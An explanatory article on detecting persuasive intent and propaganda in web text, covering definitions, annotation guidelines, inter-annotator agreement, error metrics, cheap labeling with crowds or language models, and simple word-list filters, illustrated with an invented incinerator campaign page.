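# Detecting persuasive intent in web text with keywords and classifiers

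## What a persuasion detector looks for and why people build one

Persuasion detection is the automatic search for text written to change what readers believe or do. It is part of natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, but its ideas come from older research on propaganda in history, psychology and communication. The tools range from simple word lists to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. People use them on news archives, social media posts and the web pages used to train new language models.

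A small example shows what the tools do. Suppose a web crawler, a program that collects pages automatically, has saved this invented page from a site called Northfield Residents:

> The council plans to burn 200,000 tonnes of other towns' rubbish half a mile from our primary school. Ask yourself who profits. Councillor Hale promises the incinerator is safe. Hale also promised the bypass would cost £4 million, and it cost £11 million. Do we want our children breathing Hale's next mistake? Come to the town hall on Thursday and say no to this toxic scheme. Not here, not ever.

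A lexicon, a list of words whose presence counts as a signal, would probably match only "toxic", which it would also match in a chemistry lesson. A technique classifier, a model trained on passages that people labeled by hand, might find three devices: doubt ("Ask yourself who profits"), an appeal to fear (the children) and a slogan at the end. A stance detector measures a text's position toward one named target. If the target were "the incinerator", it would return "against" for this page and also for an engineer's dry memo recommending a different site. A blocked-domain list, which rejects pages by web address, would let the page through because nobody has listed a small-town residents' group.

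Suppose the page was written either by a worried parent or by a public relations firm that invented Northfield Residents for a rival waste company. The words are the same in both cases, so all four outputs are the same too. Most people would still want to call the firm's page something worse.

### Intent, form and effect

The word "persuasive" can describe an author, a text or what happens to a reader. Persuasive intent is the author's aim of changing what readers believe or do. Persuasive form is anything on the page that often accompanies that aim, such as loaded words or appeals to fear. Persuasive effect is the change that takes place in readers. A text can easily have one of these without another. For example, the Northfield page might persuade nobody, and a table of emissions that a laboratory published only for its records might turn the whole town against the plant.

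Researchers mostly study whether a text tries to persuade, and set aside whether it succeeds. *An Unsupervised Domain-Independent Framework for Automated Detection of Persuasion Tactics in Text* (2019) splits successful persuasion into an attempt and its uptake by the other party, and deals only with the attempt. Under the annotation guide in *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language* (2024), annotators, the people who label examples by hand, are supposed to ignore whether the text persuaded them and judge whether they "interpret an inherent intent in the text". This is sensible because readers' reactions can't be measured from a folder of web pages alone. But the "intent" in such a label is an impression the annotator got from the form of the text, and a model trained on these labels learns to predict that impression.

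Other fields that need to establish intent look beyond the text. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024), a law on political advertising, covers messages "liable and designed to influence" a vote or a piece of legislation. Under its preamble, that design should be evident from the circumstances and not inferred from impact alone. The law lists seven features to weigh: content, language, sponsor, context, means of publication, target audience and objective. A text classifier receives only the first two. In their textbook *Propaganda & Persuasion* (2015), the communication scholars Jowett and O'Donnell set out a ten-step plan for analysing a campaign. One step covers persuasive devices, while others cover the propagandist's identity, the structure of the organisation and the audience's reaction. They write that finding the purpose takes "considerable investigation".

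Better evidence of intent comes from who published a text, who paid for it and who else was publishing the same thing. Jowett and O'Donnell describe a case of the last kind. In 2003 newspapers across the United States printed letters, apparently from American soldiers, about successes in rebuilding Iraq. A search by Gannett News Service found identical letters in 11 papers. Reporters questioned six of the soldiers whose names appeared on the letters, and all six denied writing them, although they agreed with the contents. A classifier reading only one of those letters would have had no evidence of intent, because the evidence was that other papers had printed the same letter.

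Some researchers try to detect intent directly. *PropaInsight* (2024) treats techniques, emotional appeals and underlying intent as separate elements of propaganda, and has a model describe the intent in its own words. In *MALicious INTent Dataset and Inoculating LLMs for Enhanced Disinformation Detection*, Modzelewski, Sosnowski and colleagues (2026) worked with fact-checking experts to label 1,600 news articles for five kinds of malicious intent, including undermining public institutions and changing political views. The annotators first decided whether an article was disinformation, and only those judged to be disinformation could receive an intent label. The paper's premise is that credible content is free of malicious intent, which by definition rules out accurate articles written with such intent, even though a good deal of propaganda is true.

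### Propaganda, advocacy, framing and viewpoint

Jowett and O'Donnell define propaganda as the "deliberate, systematic attempt to shape perceptions, manipulate cognitions ..." to get a response that serves the propagandist. Under this definition, propaganda does not have to contain lies. They distinguish it from persuasion by who benefits. A persuader offers something that meets the audience's needs as well as the persuader's own, whereas a propagandist pursues the propagandist's ends whether or not the audience gains.

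Advocacy is open argument for a position, and it may be honest and well sourced. The parent's version of the Northfield page is advocacy, though somewhat overheated. The public relations firm's version is propaganda because it hides who is directing the campaign and why. The distinction isn't always clear, since a campaigning charity with a press office is also organised and deliberate, and some propaganda openly names its sponsor.

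A frame is the aspect of an issue that a text makes central, such as cost, morality or security. Every text has to emphasise something, so framing is not manipulative in itself. It becomes manipulative when the author picks the frame to keep readers from noticing something they would want to weigh. For example, Jowett and O'Donnell describe a bill that the Montana Senate considered in 2013. Its harmless-sounding title, "The Wildlife Recovery Act", gave no hint that it would have allowed unlimited licences to hunt with hounds and to kill black bears, mountain lions and wolves.

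Text-only detection has trouble with selective use of facts. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles*, Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues (2019) built a widely known list of propaganda techniques, limited to those that annotators can judge without looking anything up. They left out card stacking, which means presenting only the facts that favour one side, because spotting it requires comparing the article with outside sources. A careful propagandist could rely almost entirely on card stacking and avoid every technique on the list.

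Finally, viewpoint is the position or political side that a text supports, regardless of how the argument is made. The Northfield page and the engineer's memo share a viewpoint but differ in almost every other way.

### Four cases that strain the definitions

A charity appeal such as "Give £10 before midnight and a family eats this week" is plainly meant to persuade, and it uses pity and urgency to do so. Jowett and O'Donnell class fund-raising as ordinary persuasion of people who already agree. But they class charities that raise money for research and spend it on administration as "gray" propaganda, where the source or accuracy of a message is uncertain. They also describe a 1960s appeal for "truth dollars" to support Radio Free Europe, a station that the CIA secretly financed and controlled. The appeal's real purpose was to hide the CIA's money. A reader would need the organizations' financial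 accounts to tell these appeals apart, because their wording doesn't distinguish them.

A newspaper editorial openly advocates a viewpoint, but a good one may argue calmly from statistics, and a detector of loaded language will then miss it. Under the European Union law, opinions under a publisher's editorial responsibility are not political advertising unless a third party has paid for them, so the same column can be classified either way depending on payment.

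The public-health notice is harder to classify. Suppose a ministry urges parents to vaccinate their children. The campaign is organised and deliberate, and it seeks a response the ministry wants. Jowett and O'Donnell note that the British Library's 2013 exhibition on propaganda included warnings about disease. By their test of who benefits, however, the notice is persuasion, because the parents gain too. A parent who believes vaccines are harmful will deny that and call the notice propaganda. Whoever labels the notice must first take a side on vaccines, so what was meant to be a judgement about persuasion also becomes a judgement about viewpoint.

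A state news agency's accurate, flatly written report of an earthquake has no persuasive form. Jowett and O'Donnell would still count it as "white" propaganda, meaning accurate information from a source that identifies itself, if the agency publishes such reports to build trust that it can use later. Da San Martino and colleagues note that propagandistic outlets run objective articles to gain credibility, so labeling every article from such an outlet as propaganda introduces errors. An outlet-derived label, which an article gets only because of the site that published it, describes a property of the publisher that can change while the text stays the same.

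Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, show how much the labels on web pages can change while the text stays the same. They collected state media pages from web crawls and took their labels from State Media Monitor, a database that grades media companies on funding, ownership and editorial control. In 2025 the database moved the U.S. Agency for Global Media, the parent of Voice of America, from "independent" to "controlled". As a result, 58.3% of the 15.7 million English-language pages from American state media now count as controlled, while none would have under the earlier grading. That doesn't make the grading wrong, since control over a broadcaster is good evidence about intent. But a text classifier trained on such labels has to find, in the wording, a distinction that someone drew by looking at company structure.

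### Counting the errors

To compare detectors, people count their mistakes against labels they trust. Suppose 1,000 pages, of which 100 truly have persuasive intent, and a detector that produces these invented counts:

| | Persuasive intent | No persuasive intent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector flags the page | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Detector passes the page | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

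Precision is the share of flagged pages that are persuasive, here 80 of 170 (47%). Recall is the share of persuasive pages that the detector flagged, 80 of 100 (80%). The false-positive rate is the share of non-persuasive pages that it flagged, 90 of 900 (10%). F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall (twice their product divided by their sum), which is 0.59. Accuracy is the share of all pages that the detector classified correctly, 890 of 1,000 (89%). That figure is misleading because a detector that never flagged anything would score 90%.

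Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of documents that belong to the class. In the table it is 10%. If it were 1%, a detector with the same recall and false-positive rate would flag 8 persuasive pages and 99 others, and its precision would drop to about 7%.

F1 scores for detecting intent vary by the type of intent. When Modzelewski and colleagues tested models on one type at a time, the best score was 0.74 for promoting anti-scientific views, compared with 0.12 for random guessing, and 0.50 for changing political views, compared with 0.16. Models they trained to assign all five labels together did better, with a weighted average of up to 0.82. Stronger models have since come out, but the hardest category was changing political views, which is the closest to the everyday political persuasion that most users of a detector have in mind.

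All of these measures assume that the trusted labels are right. An agreement coefficient gives some check on that, by measuring how far annotators agree beyond chance. A value of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The best known is Cohen's kappa, for two annotators; Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to larger groups. Read the table again, with one annotator in the rows and another in the columns. They agree on 890 pages, or 89%. But one annotator flags 17% of pages and the other 10%, so by luck alone they would agree on 76.4%: 1.7% where both flag and 74.7% where both pass. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the most there could have been:

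(0.89 − 0.764) / (1 − 0.764) ≈ 0.53

Percentage agreement therefore makes a dataset's labels look more reliable than they are when most pages aren't persuasive. Modzelewski and colleagues' annotators agreed on 85.31% of credibility labels and 65.19% of intent labels before any discussion. These raw percentages aren't comparable with a kappa from another study, but the gap between them suggests that intent is harder to judge from a page than credibility.

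*ClimateCheck 2026* (2026), which covers the classification of climate disinformation, warns that kappa and alpha can look misleadingly low for rare labels, because annotators who mostly agree that a label is absent raise the agreement expected by chance. It therefore also reports positive agreement, which is twice the number of pages both annotators flagged, divided by the sum of their separate totals. For the table, that is 160/270, or 0.59, the same calculation as F1. In *ClimateCheck 2026*, kappa over all the labels together ranged from 0.75 to 0.82 between pairs of annotators, but positive agreement on the most frequent disinformation labels was only 0.57 to 0.59, so the kappas alone would make those labels look more reliable than they are.

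### Who uses detectors, and which mistake costs them most

People who build training data for language models want to know what the models will learn from it. Some are concerned about a particular source. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), for example, describes filtering Russian-language pages by domain and topic to keep out state propaganda, and Waight, Yang and colleagues give reason for this concern in *State media control influences large language models*. For a builder who deletes whatever a general detector flags, false positives are probably the worse error. At the rates in the table, 90 of every 170 deleted pages are wrongly flagged, and nobody is likely to look at them again. One missed page does little harm in a large corpus, but missed pages do more harm when one campaign supplies thousands of them or when a language has little other text.

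Social scientists measure how much propaganda an outlet publishes, or whether the amount has grown. They can tolerate a high error rate if they know what it is. If a detector with 80% recall and a 10% false-positive rate flags 170 of 1,000 pages, they can calculate that 100 are persuasive. But an error rate that differs between the groups they compare invalidates their results. Suppose two newspapers each publish 100 persuasive pages in 1,000, and the detector has 80% recall on both but a false-positive rate of 10% on the first and 5% on the second. It flags 170 pages from the first and 125 from the second, so the first appears to publish over a third more propaganda.

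Moderators decide what stays up on a platform, so a false positive can make someone lose a post or an account. The European Union law is cautious about this. It exempts political opinions that people express in a personal capacity, imposes no general duty to monitor political content, and makes sponsors declare whether an advertisement is political. Precision matters most to a moderator who removes posts automatically. A moderator who only sends flagged posts to a human reviewer can tolerate many false alarms but needs high recall, because the reviewer never sees the posts the detector misses.

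## Defining the label and getting people to agree on it

Annotators need a written definition of persuasion before they can label text. Many researchers define it by listing techniques, such as slogans and insults, because these are easier to identify than "an attempt to persuade".

### From seven devices to 25 techniques

Lists of propaganda techniques go back to Clyde Miller, an American educator who in the late 1930s taught the public to watch for seven devices: name calling, glittering generalities (vague words of praise such as "freedom"), transfer (borrowing the prestige of a flag or a church), testimonial, plain folks ("I'm just like you"), card stacking and bandwagon. Later lists are longer. Da San Martino and colleagues counted at least 24 techniques in one handbook of argument and 69 on Wikipedia. The lists differ mainly because some authors skip techniques or merge several under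 one name.

The Propaganda Techniques Corpus of 2019 lists 18 techniques. Name calling and bandwagon keep the names Miller used, and testimonial becomes part of appeal to authority. Name calling covers labels the audience loves as well as labels it hates, so it includes some of Miller's glittering generalities. The corpus has no category for plain folks. Several of the additions, such as straw man and red herring, are fallacies from the study of logic and argument.

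The six below show the range of techniques. The definitions paraphrase the 2019 list, and the examples are invented and concern the dispute over the Northfield incinerator.

| Technique | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | Words with strong emotional implications | "this toxic scheme" |
| Name calling | Labeling the target as something the audience hates, fears or admires | "the not-in-my-back-yard brigade" |
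| Appeal to authority | Treating a claim as true because an expert backs it, with no other evidence | "The county engineer says it's safe, so it is." |
| Black-and-white fallacy | Presenting two options as if there were no others | "Either we build it or rubbish piles up in the streets." |
| Whataboutism | Charging an opponent with hypocrisy without disproving the argument | "They complain about smoke, but half of them burn logs at home." |
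| Straw man | Swapping an opponent's claim for a similar one and refuting that | "Residents want a town with no bins, which is absurd." |

None of these techniques proves dishonesty. A nurse who writes "the health ministry recommends this vaccine" and gives no other evidence has appealed to authority. One of the bandwagon examples in the 2019 list is just a poll result in which 57% of people say they would vote for Clinton.

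The next widely used list came from SemEval-2023, one of a series of competitions in which research teams run their systems on the same data. *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026) describes how the list grew to 23 techniques in six groups. Attacks on reputation target the people in a debate rather than the topic. Justifications support a statement with an appeal, for example to fear, patriotism or popularity. Simplifications leave out causes, consequences or choices, and distractions draw attention away from the subject. Calls, which include slogans, urge the reader to act or think in a certain way. Manipulative wording covers loaded, vague or exaggerated language. The paper's own corpus of Bulgarian, Polish and Russian texts uses a version with 25 techniques, which adds appeal to pity and false equivalence.

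These changes matter to anyone who reuses the data. An annotator could reasonably find no technique, one or two in the charity's appeal for £10 before midnight, depending on which list they used. The 2019 list has no entry for urgency or pity, the 2023 list has "appeal to time", and the 25-technique list also has "appeal to pity". The same name can also have different meanings. In the 2019 list, whataboutism means a charge of hypocrisy. The later lists have a separate "appeal to hypocrisy" among the attacks on reputation and keep whataboutism as a form of distraction. Someone who merges the 2019 data with later data by matching names will therefore put different techniques under one label.

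### Marking the technique and not the message

Da San Martino and colleagues hired professional annotators, who worked with a flowchart open beside each article. The flowchart sorts the 18 techniques with a series of questions, the first of which separates faulty reasoning from appeals to emotion. For "Either we build it or rubbish piles up in the streets", an annotator would take the branch for faulty reasoning and keep answering questions until only the black-and-white fallacy was left. Clicking on a technique opened an explanation with examples. The annotator then highlighted the shortest stretch of text that contained the technique. Annotators could give the same words a second label, since a sentence that casts doubt on someone often also uses loaded language.

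Under the instructions, annotators also had to distance themselves from the contents and spot "propagandistic techniques, not their message", to keep their opinions out of the labels. An annotator who thinks the incinerator is dangerous should still mark "toxic scheme".

This works better for some techniques than for others. Anyone can recognise a slogan, whatever it is for. But to mark an exaggeration, annotators need some idea of how big the thing really is, and to mark causal oversimplification, they have to believe there were other causes. The guidelines' example of causal oversimplification is the claim that the Second World War would never have happened if France had not declared war on Germany, which few people would defend. An annotator's judgment of the claim that a tax cut caused a deficit would depend on economics, and probably on politics too.

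Piskorski and colleagues found that the hardest techniques to spot were those that blend into ordinary reasoning. To catch a straw man, for instance, an annotator has to remember what the opponent said earlier and notice a slight distortion. This may partly explain why the 2019 corpus contains 2,547 instances of loaded language and only 15 of straw man. Straw men may simply be rare in news articles, but we can't tell from counts like these whether a technique is rare or annotators are missing it.

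Expert labeling is slow. Annotating the 451 articles in the 2019 corpus took 395 hours, or about 53 minutes per article. At that rate, a million articles would take roughly 440 working years. Small expert datasets also depend heavily on which texts go into them. Of the 451 articles, 372 came from 13 outlets that the rating website Media Bias/Fact Check had classed as propagandistic. Most of those outlets are on the American right, so the annotators saw few examples of left-wing propaganda.

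### How much annotators agree, and about what

Two annotators first read each article in the 2019 corpus separately. Da San Martino and colleagues compared their markings using gamma, an agreement coefficient that accounts for both a marked passage's location and its assigned technique. Gamma was 0.24 and 0.28 for the two teams of annotators. It rose only to 0.30 and 0.34 when the researchers ignored the technique and compared the passages alone, so the main difficulty was agreeing on which passages to mark, rather than choosing among the 18 techniques. In 11,122 cases, only one annotator marked a passage, and after discussion the teams kept 5,921 of these markings. The finished corpus has 7,485 instances in all, so by these counts a single annotator missed a large share of what the pair eventually accepted.

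Research on biased news shows the same pattern. *In Plain Sight* (Fan, White and colleagues, 2019) presents BASIL, a dataset of 100 sets of three articles, each set covering one event as reported by Fox News, The New York Times and HuffPost. Annotators marked lexical bias, which lies in the wording, and informational bias, which lies in facts that the writer includes to sway the reader. For example, a story about elephant-hunting trophies shows informational bias when it mentions a photograph of Donald Trump's son holding a severed tail. When the researchers treated one annotator's markings as correct and scored the other's against them, F1 was 0.34 for informational bias and 0.14 for lexical bias. But where two annotators had marked overlapping text, they agreed well on whom the bias was aimed at (kappa 0.92) and whether it was favourable (0.84).

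This means that the marked passages in a training set are more reliably labeled than the unmarked ones. A classifier learns from both, and many of the unmarked examples will be persuasive passages that annotators missed.

It also explains why people can agree about an article while disagreeing about its parts. Suppose an article contains ten loaded passages, and each annotator has a 30% chance of noticing each one. Two annotators will mark about three passages each and have about one in common, which gives an F1 of around 0.3. Yet each has a 97% chance of noticing at least one, so they will almost always agree that the article contains loaded language. BASIL's annotators also ranked each set of three articles from most liberal to most conservative, without knowing which outlet each came from. Only 17 of the 100 sets had Fox News ranked as more liberal, or HuffPost as more conservative, than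 its reputation would suggest. This compares annotators with the outlets' reputations rather than with each other, but it suggests that overall impressions can be fairly stable even when annotators mark different passages.

High agreement on whole articles can also be uninformative. In the corpus of Piskorski and colleagues, between 46% and 59% of sentences contain at least one technique, depending on the language. If annotators are asked whether a document contains any technique, they will say yes to nearly every parliamentary debate, so they could agree perfectly without distinguishing one debate from another. The question has to be how much persuasion a document contains, and missed passages affect that answer.

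Untrained people agree less. For *MBIC*, Spinde, Rudnitckaia and colleagues (2021) showed 1,700 sentences from American news to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Ten workers labeled each sentence as biased or impartial without seeing the surrounding text. Kappa was 0.21, and 149 sentences got no final label because neither answer had a majority.

Experience seems to help. For *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (Hinterreiter, 2026), three researchers who had done such work before marked biased words in 15 short news statements. Alpha was 0.47 for all three and 0.61 for the two most experienced. In one statement about abortion and the midterm elections, all three marked "grappling" and "Team Blue made a risky bet", but only two marked "curdling", which described the economy.

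The highest kappa, 0.71, comes from *HQP* (Maarouf, Bär and colleagues, 2023), a dataset of 30,000 Twitter posts about the war in Ukraine. Two paid online workers labeled each post as propaganda or not.

| Study | Who labeled | What they judged | Agreement before discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Da San Martino and colleagues | Two professionals per article | Which passages use which technique | Gamma 0.24 and 0.28 |
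| Fan and colleagues | Two annotators per article | Which passages are biased | F1 0.34 (information), 0.14 (wording) |
| Spinde and colleagues | Ten crowd workers per sentence | Whether the sentence is biased | Kappa 0.21 |
| Hinterreiter | Three researchers | Which words are biased | Alpha 0.47 |
| Maarouf and colleagues | Two screened crowd workers per post | Whether the post is pro-Russian propaganda | Kappa 0.71 |

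The measures differ, so the table doesn't rank the annotators by skill. But how could the crowd workers in the last row agree so well on a concept as hard to define as propaganda?

Quality control partly explains the agreement. Maarouf and colleagues recruited only students who spoke English as a first language and had a good record on the site. They revised the instructions three times, until agreement on a trial sample passed 0.8. They also discarded and repeated any batch in which the two workers agreed too little or made too many mistakes against the researchers' own labels. They repeated 7.5% of batches, which by design raises the final kappa somewhat.

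The other part is the definition. The instructions quote Clyde Miller, who defined propaganda as expression "deliberately designed to influence opinions or actions" toward predetermined ends, but then exclude propaganda that doesn't favour the Russian government. One post is labelled "not propaganda", though Miller would surely have called it propaganda. It demands an end to Russian aggression in capital letters, calls for closing the sky over Ukraine and finishes with two slogans as hashtags.

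That is the right label for tracking a Russian campaign, but it makes the question much easier, because workers can often answer it by asking which side a post is on. A classifier trained on these labels can also learn to label posts by side. The kappa of 0.71 shows that the workers applied the instructions consistently, but it would be just as high if they were mostly recognising viewpoint.

### How annotators' politics get into the labels

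HQP's instructions include a political side, but annotators' own views can also affect the labels when the instructions are neutral. Da San Martino and colleagues first tried ordinary crowd workers but gave up, because the propaganda techniques take so long to learn and because workers were unlikely to label a clearly propagandistic text as propaganda if they agreed with it.

They give no figures for this, but Hinterreiter tested something close to it. After a short explanation of biased language, 214 Americans marked biased words in six statements about abortion. Measured against the three researchers' labels, 76% of the words they marked were correct, but they found only 32% of the biased words. Both liberals and conservatives were worse at telling biased words from neutral ones when a statement matched their own politics. On a second measure, F1, the drop was clear only for liberals. The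 study covered only one topic and six statements, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other material.

Fan and colleagues noticed that BASIL's annotators sometimes made the opposite mistake, marking a policy they disagreed with as negative bias. A liberal annotator, for example, might read a factual statement that a politician supports an anti-abortion law as an attack on that politician. Excusing one's own side and suspecting the other both skew the labels in the same direction. If most annotators lean one way, the other side's texts will get too many labels.

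MBIC had more liberal annotators than conservative or centrist ones. Spinde and colleagues found that annotators who reported similar politics agreed more with each other, especially liberals. This suggests that annotators didn't disagree only because some were careless.

The simplest remedy researchers have tried is to hide the source. Fan and colleagues removed the outlets' names and shuffled the order of the articles, which stops annotators from judging an article by its outlet's reputation. But the annotators could still usually rank the articles in the expected political order, because they react to the position a text takes, which remains visible when the source is hidden.

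Having annotators discuss their differences is more promising. After BASIL's annotators did so, their original markings matched the final labels at an average of 0.70 for informational bias and 0.56 for lexical bias, up from 0.34 and 0.14 between individuals. The professional annotators of the 2019 corpus showed a similar rise. These gains are smaller than they look, because each annotator is compared with an answer he or she helped write. The figure would rise even if one person always gave way to the other. In one of the 2019 teams, the final labels had a gamma of 0.74 with one annotator's original markings and 0.39 with the other's.

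How BASIL's annotators settled disagreements in those discussions may matter more. When they couldn't agree whether a detail was relevant background or was there to make someone look bad, they checked the other two articles about the same event and treated the detail as relevant if another outlet had included it. This gave them a standard outside their own opinions, although three outlets can share a slant. The method also requires other coverage of the same event, which an ordinary web page such as the Northfield one doesn't have.

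A politically balanced panel stops one side from outvoting the other, but it drops the sentences the two sides disagree about, which are the ones a detector of political persuasion most needs to learn from. Suppose ten people judge a sentence, and all the liberals find it biased while all the conservatives find it fair. With seven liberals and three conservatives, the majority label is "biased". With the numbers reversed, it is "impartial". With five of each, there is no majority, so under MBIC's rules the sentence gets no label.

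The alternative is to keep the disagreement in the data. Spinde and colleagues recorded their annotators' age, education, politics and news habits so that later users could see who objected to what. A dataset can then record that most liberals and few conservatives thought a sentence was biased, which is more accurate than simply labeling it biased. The person building a filter still has to decide what it should do with the sentence, but can at least see that there is a choice to make.

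### Cheaper labels from crowds, outlets and language models

Labeling this carefully is expensive, and Haider (2026) notes that manual annotation is difficult to scale even to thousands of articles. The first way to save money is to hire crowd workers. Maarouf and colleagues paid theirs $11.40 an hour, plus the cost of screening and repeated batches. As described above, crowd workers typically miss a lot and are more lenient with texts they agree with.

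Another way to save effort is to have a classifier label text before people review it. *NewsUnfold* is a news-reading web application that highlights language a model classifies as biased and asks readers for feedback. This approach increased agreement between annotators by 26.31% but classifier performance by only 2.49%. One likely explanation is that people who start from the same highlights agree more, whether or not the highlights are correct.

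Outlet-derived labels take little work because someone else has already rated the publisher, but they mislabel a propaganda outlet's plain reporting. Haider points out that commercial ratings are static scores for a whole publisher, which also makes it hard to use them to study change over time.

Social media researchers use a similar shortcut, treating a post as propaganda if people replying to it call it propaganda. Computer scientists call such automatic labels weak labels. Maarouf and colleagues tested how much worse classifiers perform when trained on them. They trained the same three language models on different sets of labels and tested each on posts from HQP that people had labeled. Their main measure was AUC, the chance (here as a percentage) that a classifier gives a randomly chosen propaganda post a higher score than a randomly chosen other post. Random guessing would give an AUC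 of 50.

The best classifier trained on human labels scored 92.25. The best one trained on labels based on accusations, from a collection of about 3.2 million posts, scored 64.03, and classifiers trained on labels based on the source account did no better than guessing. The fairest comparison used the same posts as HQP but replaced the human labels with ones based on accusations, which lowered the score to about 57. The main problem with the weak labels was false alarms. Precision was 69% with human labels and 23% with the best weak labels, while recall fell only from 71% to about 60%.

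The gap slightly overstates the advantage of human labels. The test posts were labeled under the same instructions as the training posts, so only the classifiers trained on human labels had a chance to learn the definition they were tested on. Still, the accusations were poor labels, evidently because people on Twitter call a great many things "Russian propaganda." The accusations matched the human labels on 41% of posts, while labeling every post "not propaganda" would have matched on 85%.

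The same experiments suggest a low-cost compromise, which is to label a few hundred examples carefully by hand. With a method designed for small samples, 64 human labels were enough to beat the three million weak labels, and 512 brought the AUC to about 80.

Language models are now the obvious alternative to crowd workers because they cost less, but their error rates can be high, and the kinds of errors vary by model. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) tested three small open models, Zephyr, Mistral and Qwen, on tweets that people had already labeled. Zephyr applied harsh labels too rarely, missing 73% of the offensive tweets while wrongly flagging only 3% of the others. Mistral and Qwen did the reverse on hate speech. They missed few hateful tweets but flagged 60% and 53% of the harmless ones, respectively.

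All three models underestimated opposition to abortion in a set of tweets. Of the tweets, 67.5% opposed it, but Zephyr put the figure at 27.9% and the other two put it at 43.9%. Rewording the instructions didn't reliably help. Mistral's estimate fell to 37.1% when the prompt described it as a responsible assistant committed to safety. The estimate rose to 53.9% when the prompt asked it to reason before answering, but this was still well below the actual share.

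An accurate total can hide classification errors. Zephyr correctly estimated that 43.0% of the tweets in the hate-speech test were hateful, but only because its errors happened to cancel out. It missed 32% of the hateful tweets and flagged 24% of the harmless ones.

Kotte studied offensive language, hate speech and stance, and did not test for persuasion. The models have 7 billion parameters each, far fewer than today's leading models, so their error rates are a poor guide to how a current model would perform. The results still support labeling 50 to 100 examples by hand, with both classes well represented, and measuring the model's misses and false alarms separately before letting it label the rest. With 50 examples in a class, a measured error rate of 30% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. That is precise enough to identify a model like Zephyr as unreliable, but not to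 show whether a model wrongly flags 10% of one party's articles and 15% of the other's.

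## Simple rules: word lists, topic keywords, blocked domains and copied text

A simple rule costs almost nothing compared with careful labeling. A program can flag every page that contains certain words, covers a certain topic, comes from a certain site or repeats a known text. These rules run quickly on billions of pages, and their mistakes are easy to explain. But they detect only features that tend to accompany persuasive intent, so their accuracy depends on how strongly the two are correlated in the pages being checked.

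### Scoring text with a word list

To compute a lexicon score, a program counts each listed word, multiplies the count by the word's weight, adds up the results and divides by the length of the text:

score = sum of (weight × count) / number of words

The program flags the text if the score is above a threshold the user picked. Dividing by length keeps long pages from scoring high just because they contain more words.

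Suppose a list contains "toxic" (weight 2), "danger" (weight 1) and "betrayal" (weight 3), and the threshold is 0.1. Here are three invented sentences:

| Sentence | Weighted count | Words | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One resident called the plan "a toxic betrayal" at Tuesday's council meeting. | 5 | 12 | 0.42 |
| Inspectors found no toxic emissions and no danger to the school. | 3 | 11 | 0.27 |
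| Propagandists often use words such as "toxic", "danger" and "betrayal" to frighten readers. | 6 | 13 | 0.46 |

The program flags all three, although one reports what somebody else said, one denies that there is any danger and one teaches readers about propaganda. But it passes the Northfield Residents page, which scores 0.03 because only one of its 70 words is on the list. The page's call to "say no to this toxic scheme" scores 0.14, and its question about children breathing Hale's next mistake scores 0.

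Programmers can fix some of these errors. For negation, they usually ignore a listed word if "no" or "not" comes shortly before it. Looking back one word is enough to avoid flagging the sentence about the inspectors, but "no sign of toxic emissions" requires looking back three words, which would also make the filter ignore "toxic" in "say no to this toxic scheme". Skipping everything inside quotation marks would avoid flagging the council report, but it would also let a propagandist use any loaded word undetected by quoting someone who said it.

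No similar fix works for writing about propaganda, because nothing in the grammar of the sentence marks it. A word list will therefore tend to flag media-literacy lessons, histories of wartime posters and research papers on persuasion, which are among the pages that a person worried about propaganda would most want to keep.

### Where the lists come from

Specialists compiled some lists, such as the one in VAGO, a tool for French and English. It contains four kinds of vague expressions: generality ("some", "or"), approximation ("about", "almost"), words of degree ("old", "many") and words that depend on several qualities at once ("good", "effective"). According to *Combining Vagueness Detection with Deep Learning to Identify Fake News* (2021), a sentence's vagueness score is the number of these expressions divided by the number of words. Its subjectivity score counts only the last two kinds.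 For a longer text, the score is the share of sentences that contain at least one such expression.

*Measuring vagueness and subjectivity in texts* (2023) explains that the subjectivity score is based on the idea that some vague adjectives are reliable signs of opinion. A good filter might be cheap, quiet or clean, so two people can agree on every fact about a filter and still disagree about whether it's good. This reasoning works for "good", but less well for words of degree. The 2021 formula gives "Many old trees fell in Tuesday's storm" a subjectivity score of 2/7, or 0.29, even though the sentence expresses no opinion.

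Emotion lists apply the same arithmetic to words that express feelings such as fear and anger. In an early example, OpenNews published an analysis of articles from 15 large American news organisations from March to September 2013. Some outlets, including the Huffington Post and the Washington Post, used more emotional and biased language than others, but on average the outlets used highly emotional language with restraint.

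Instead of writing a list by hand, researchers can compare two collections of text, such as propaganda and ordinary news, and find the words that are much more common in one of them. Suppose each collection has a million words, and "regime" appears 200 times in the propaganda and 20 times in the news. The ratio is 10, and its natural logarithm, 2.3, can be used as the word's weight. Researchers usually add a small number to every count first, because otherwise a word that appeared once in the propaganda and never in the news would have an infinite ratio.

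But this method finds every difference between the two collections, and most differences have nothing to do with persuasion. Li and colleagues used this kind of calculation to find which topics were more typical of Russian state media and which of Ukrainian state media. In English, the Russian outlets stood out for covering Edward Snowden's asylum and the Libyan civil war, and the Ukrainian ones for covering the Donbas region and the Holodomor, the famine of the 1930s. These results are useful for studying what each side covers, which was the aim, but a word list based on them would flag most articles about Snowden as Russian propaganda.

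Waight and colleagues needed phrases typical of Chinese state media to test what language models had memorised. They found them with lasso regression, a statistical method that keeps only the few most predictive items. The phrases it selected for state media included formulas about Deng Xiaoping Theory and party discipline, while those for other Chinese web pages included disclaimers that the site doesn't endorse the views in its articles. A detector built from these phrases would partly detect whether a page had a legal notice at the bottom.

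One solution is to compare texts that differ only in wording. In *Linguistic Models for Analyzing and Detecting Biased Language*, Recasens, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Jurafsky (2013) found such texts on Wikipedia, where editors often rewrite sentences to remove bias. These edits keep the topic the same, so the changed words are good candidates for a list. One type of bias they found was framing bias, which includes the use of words that praise the subject or reflect one side's perspective.

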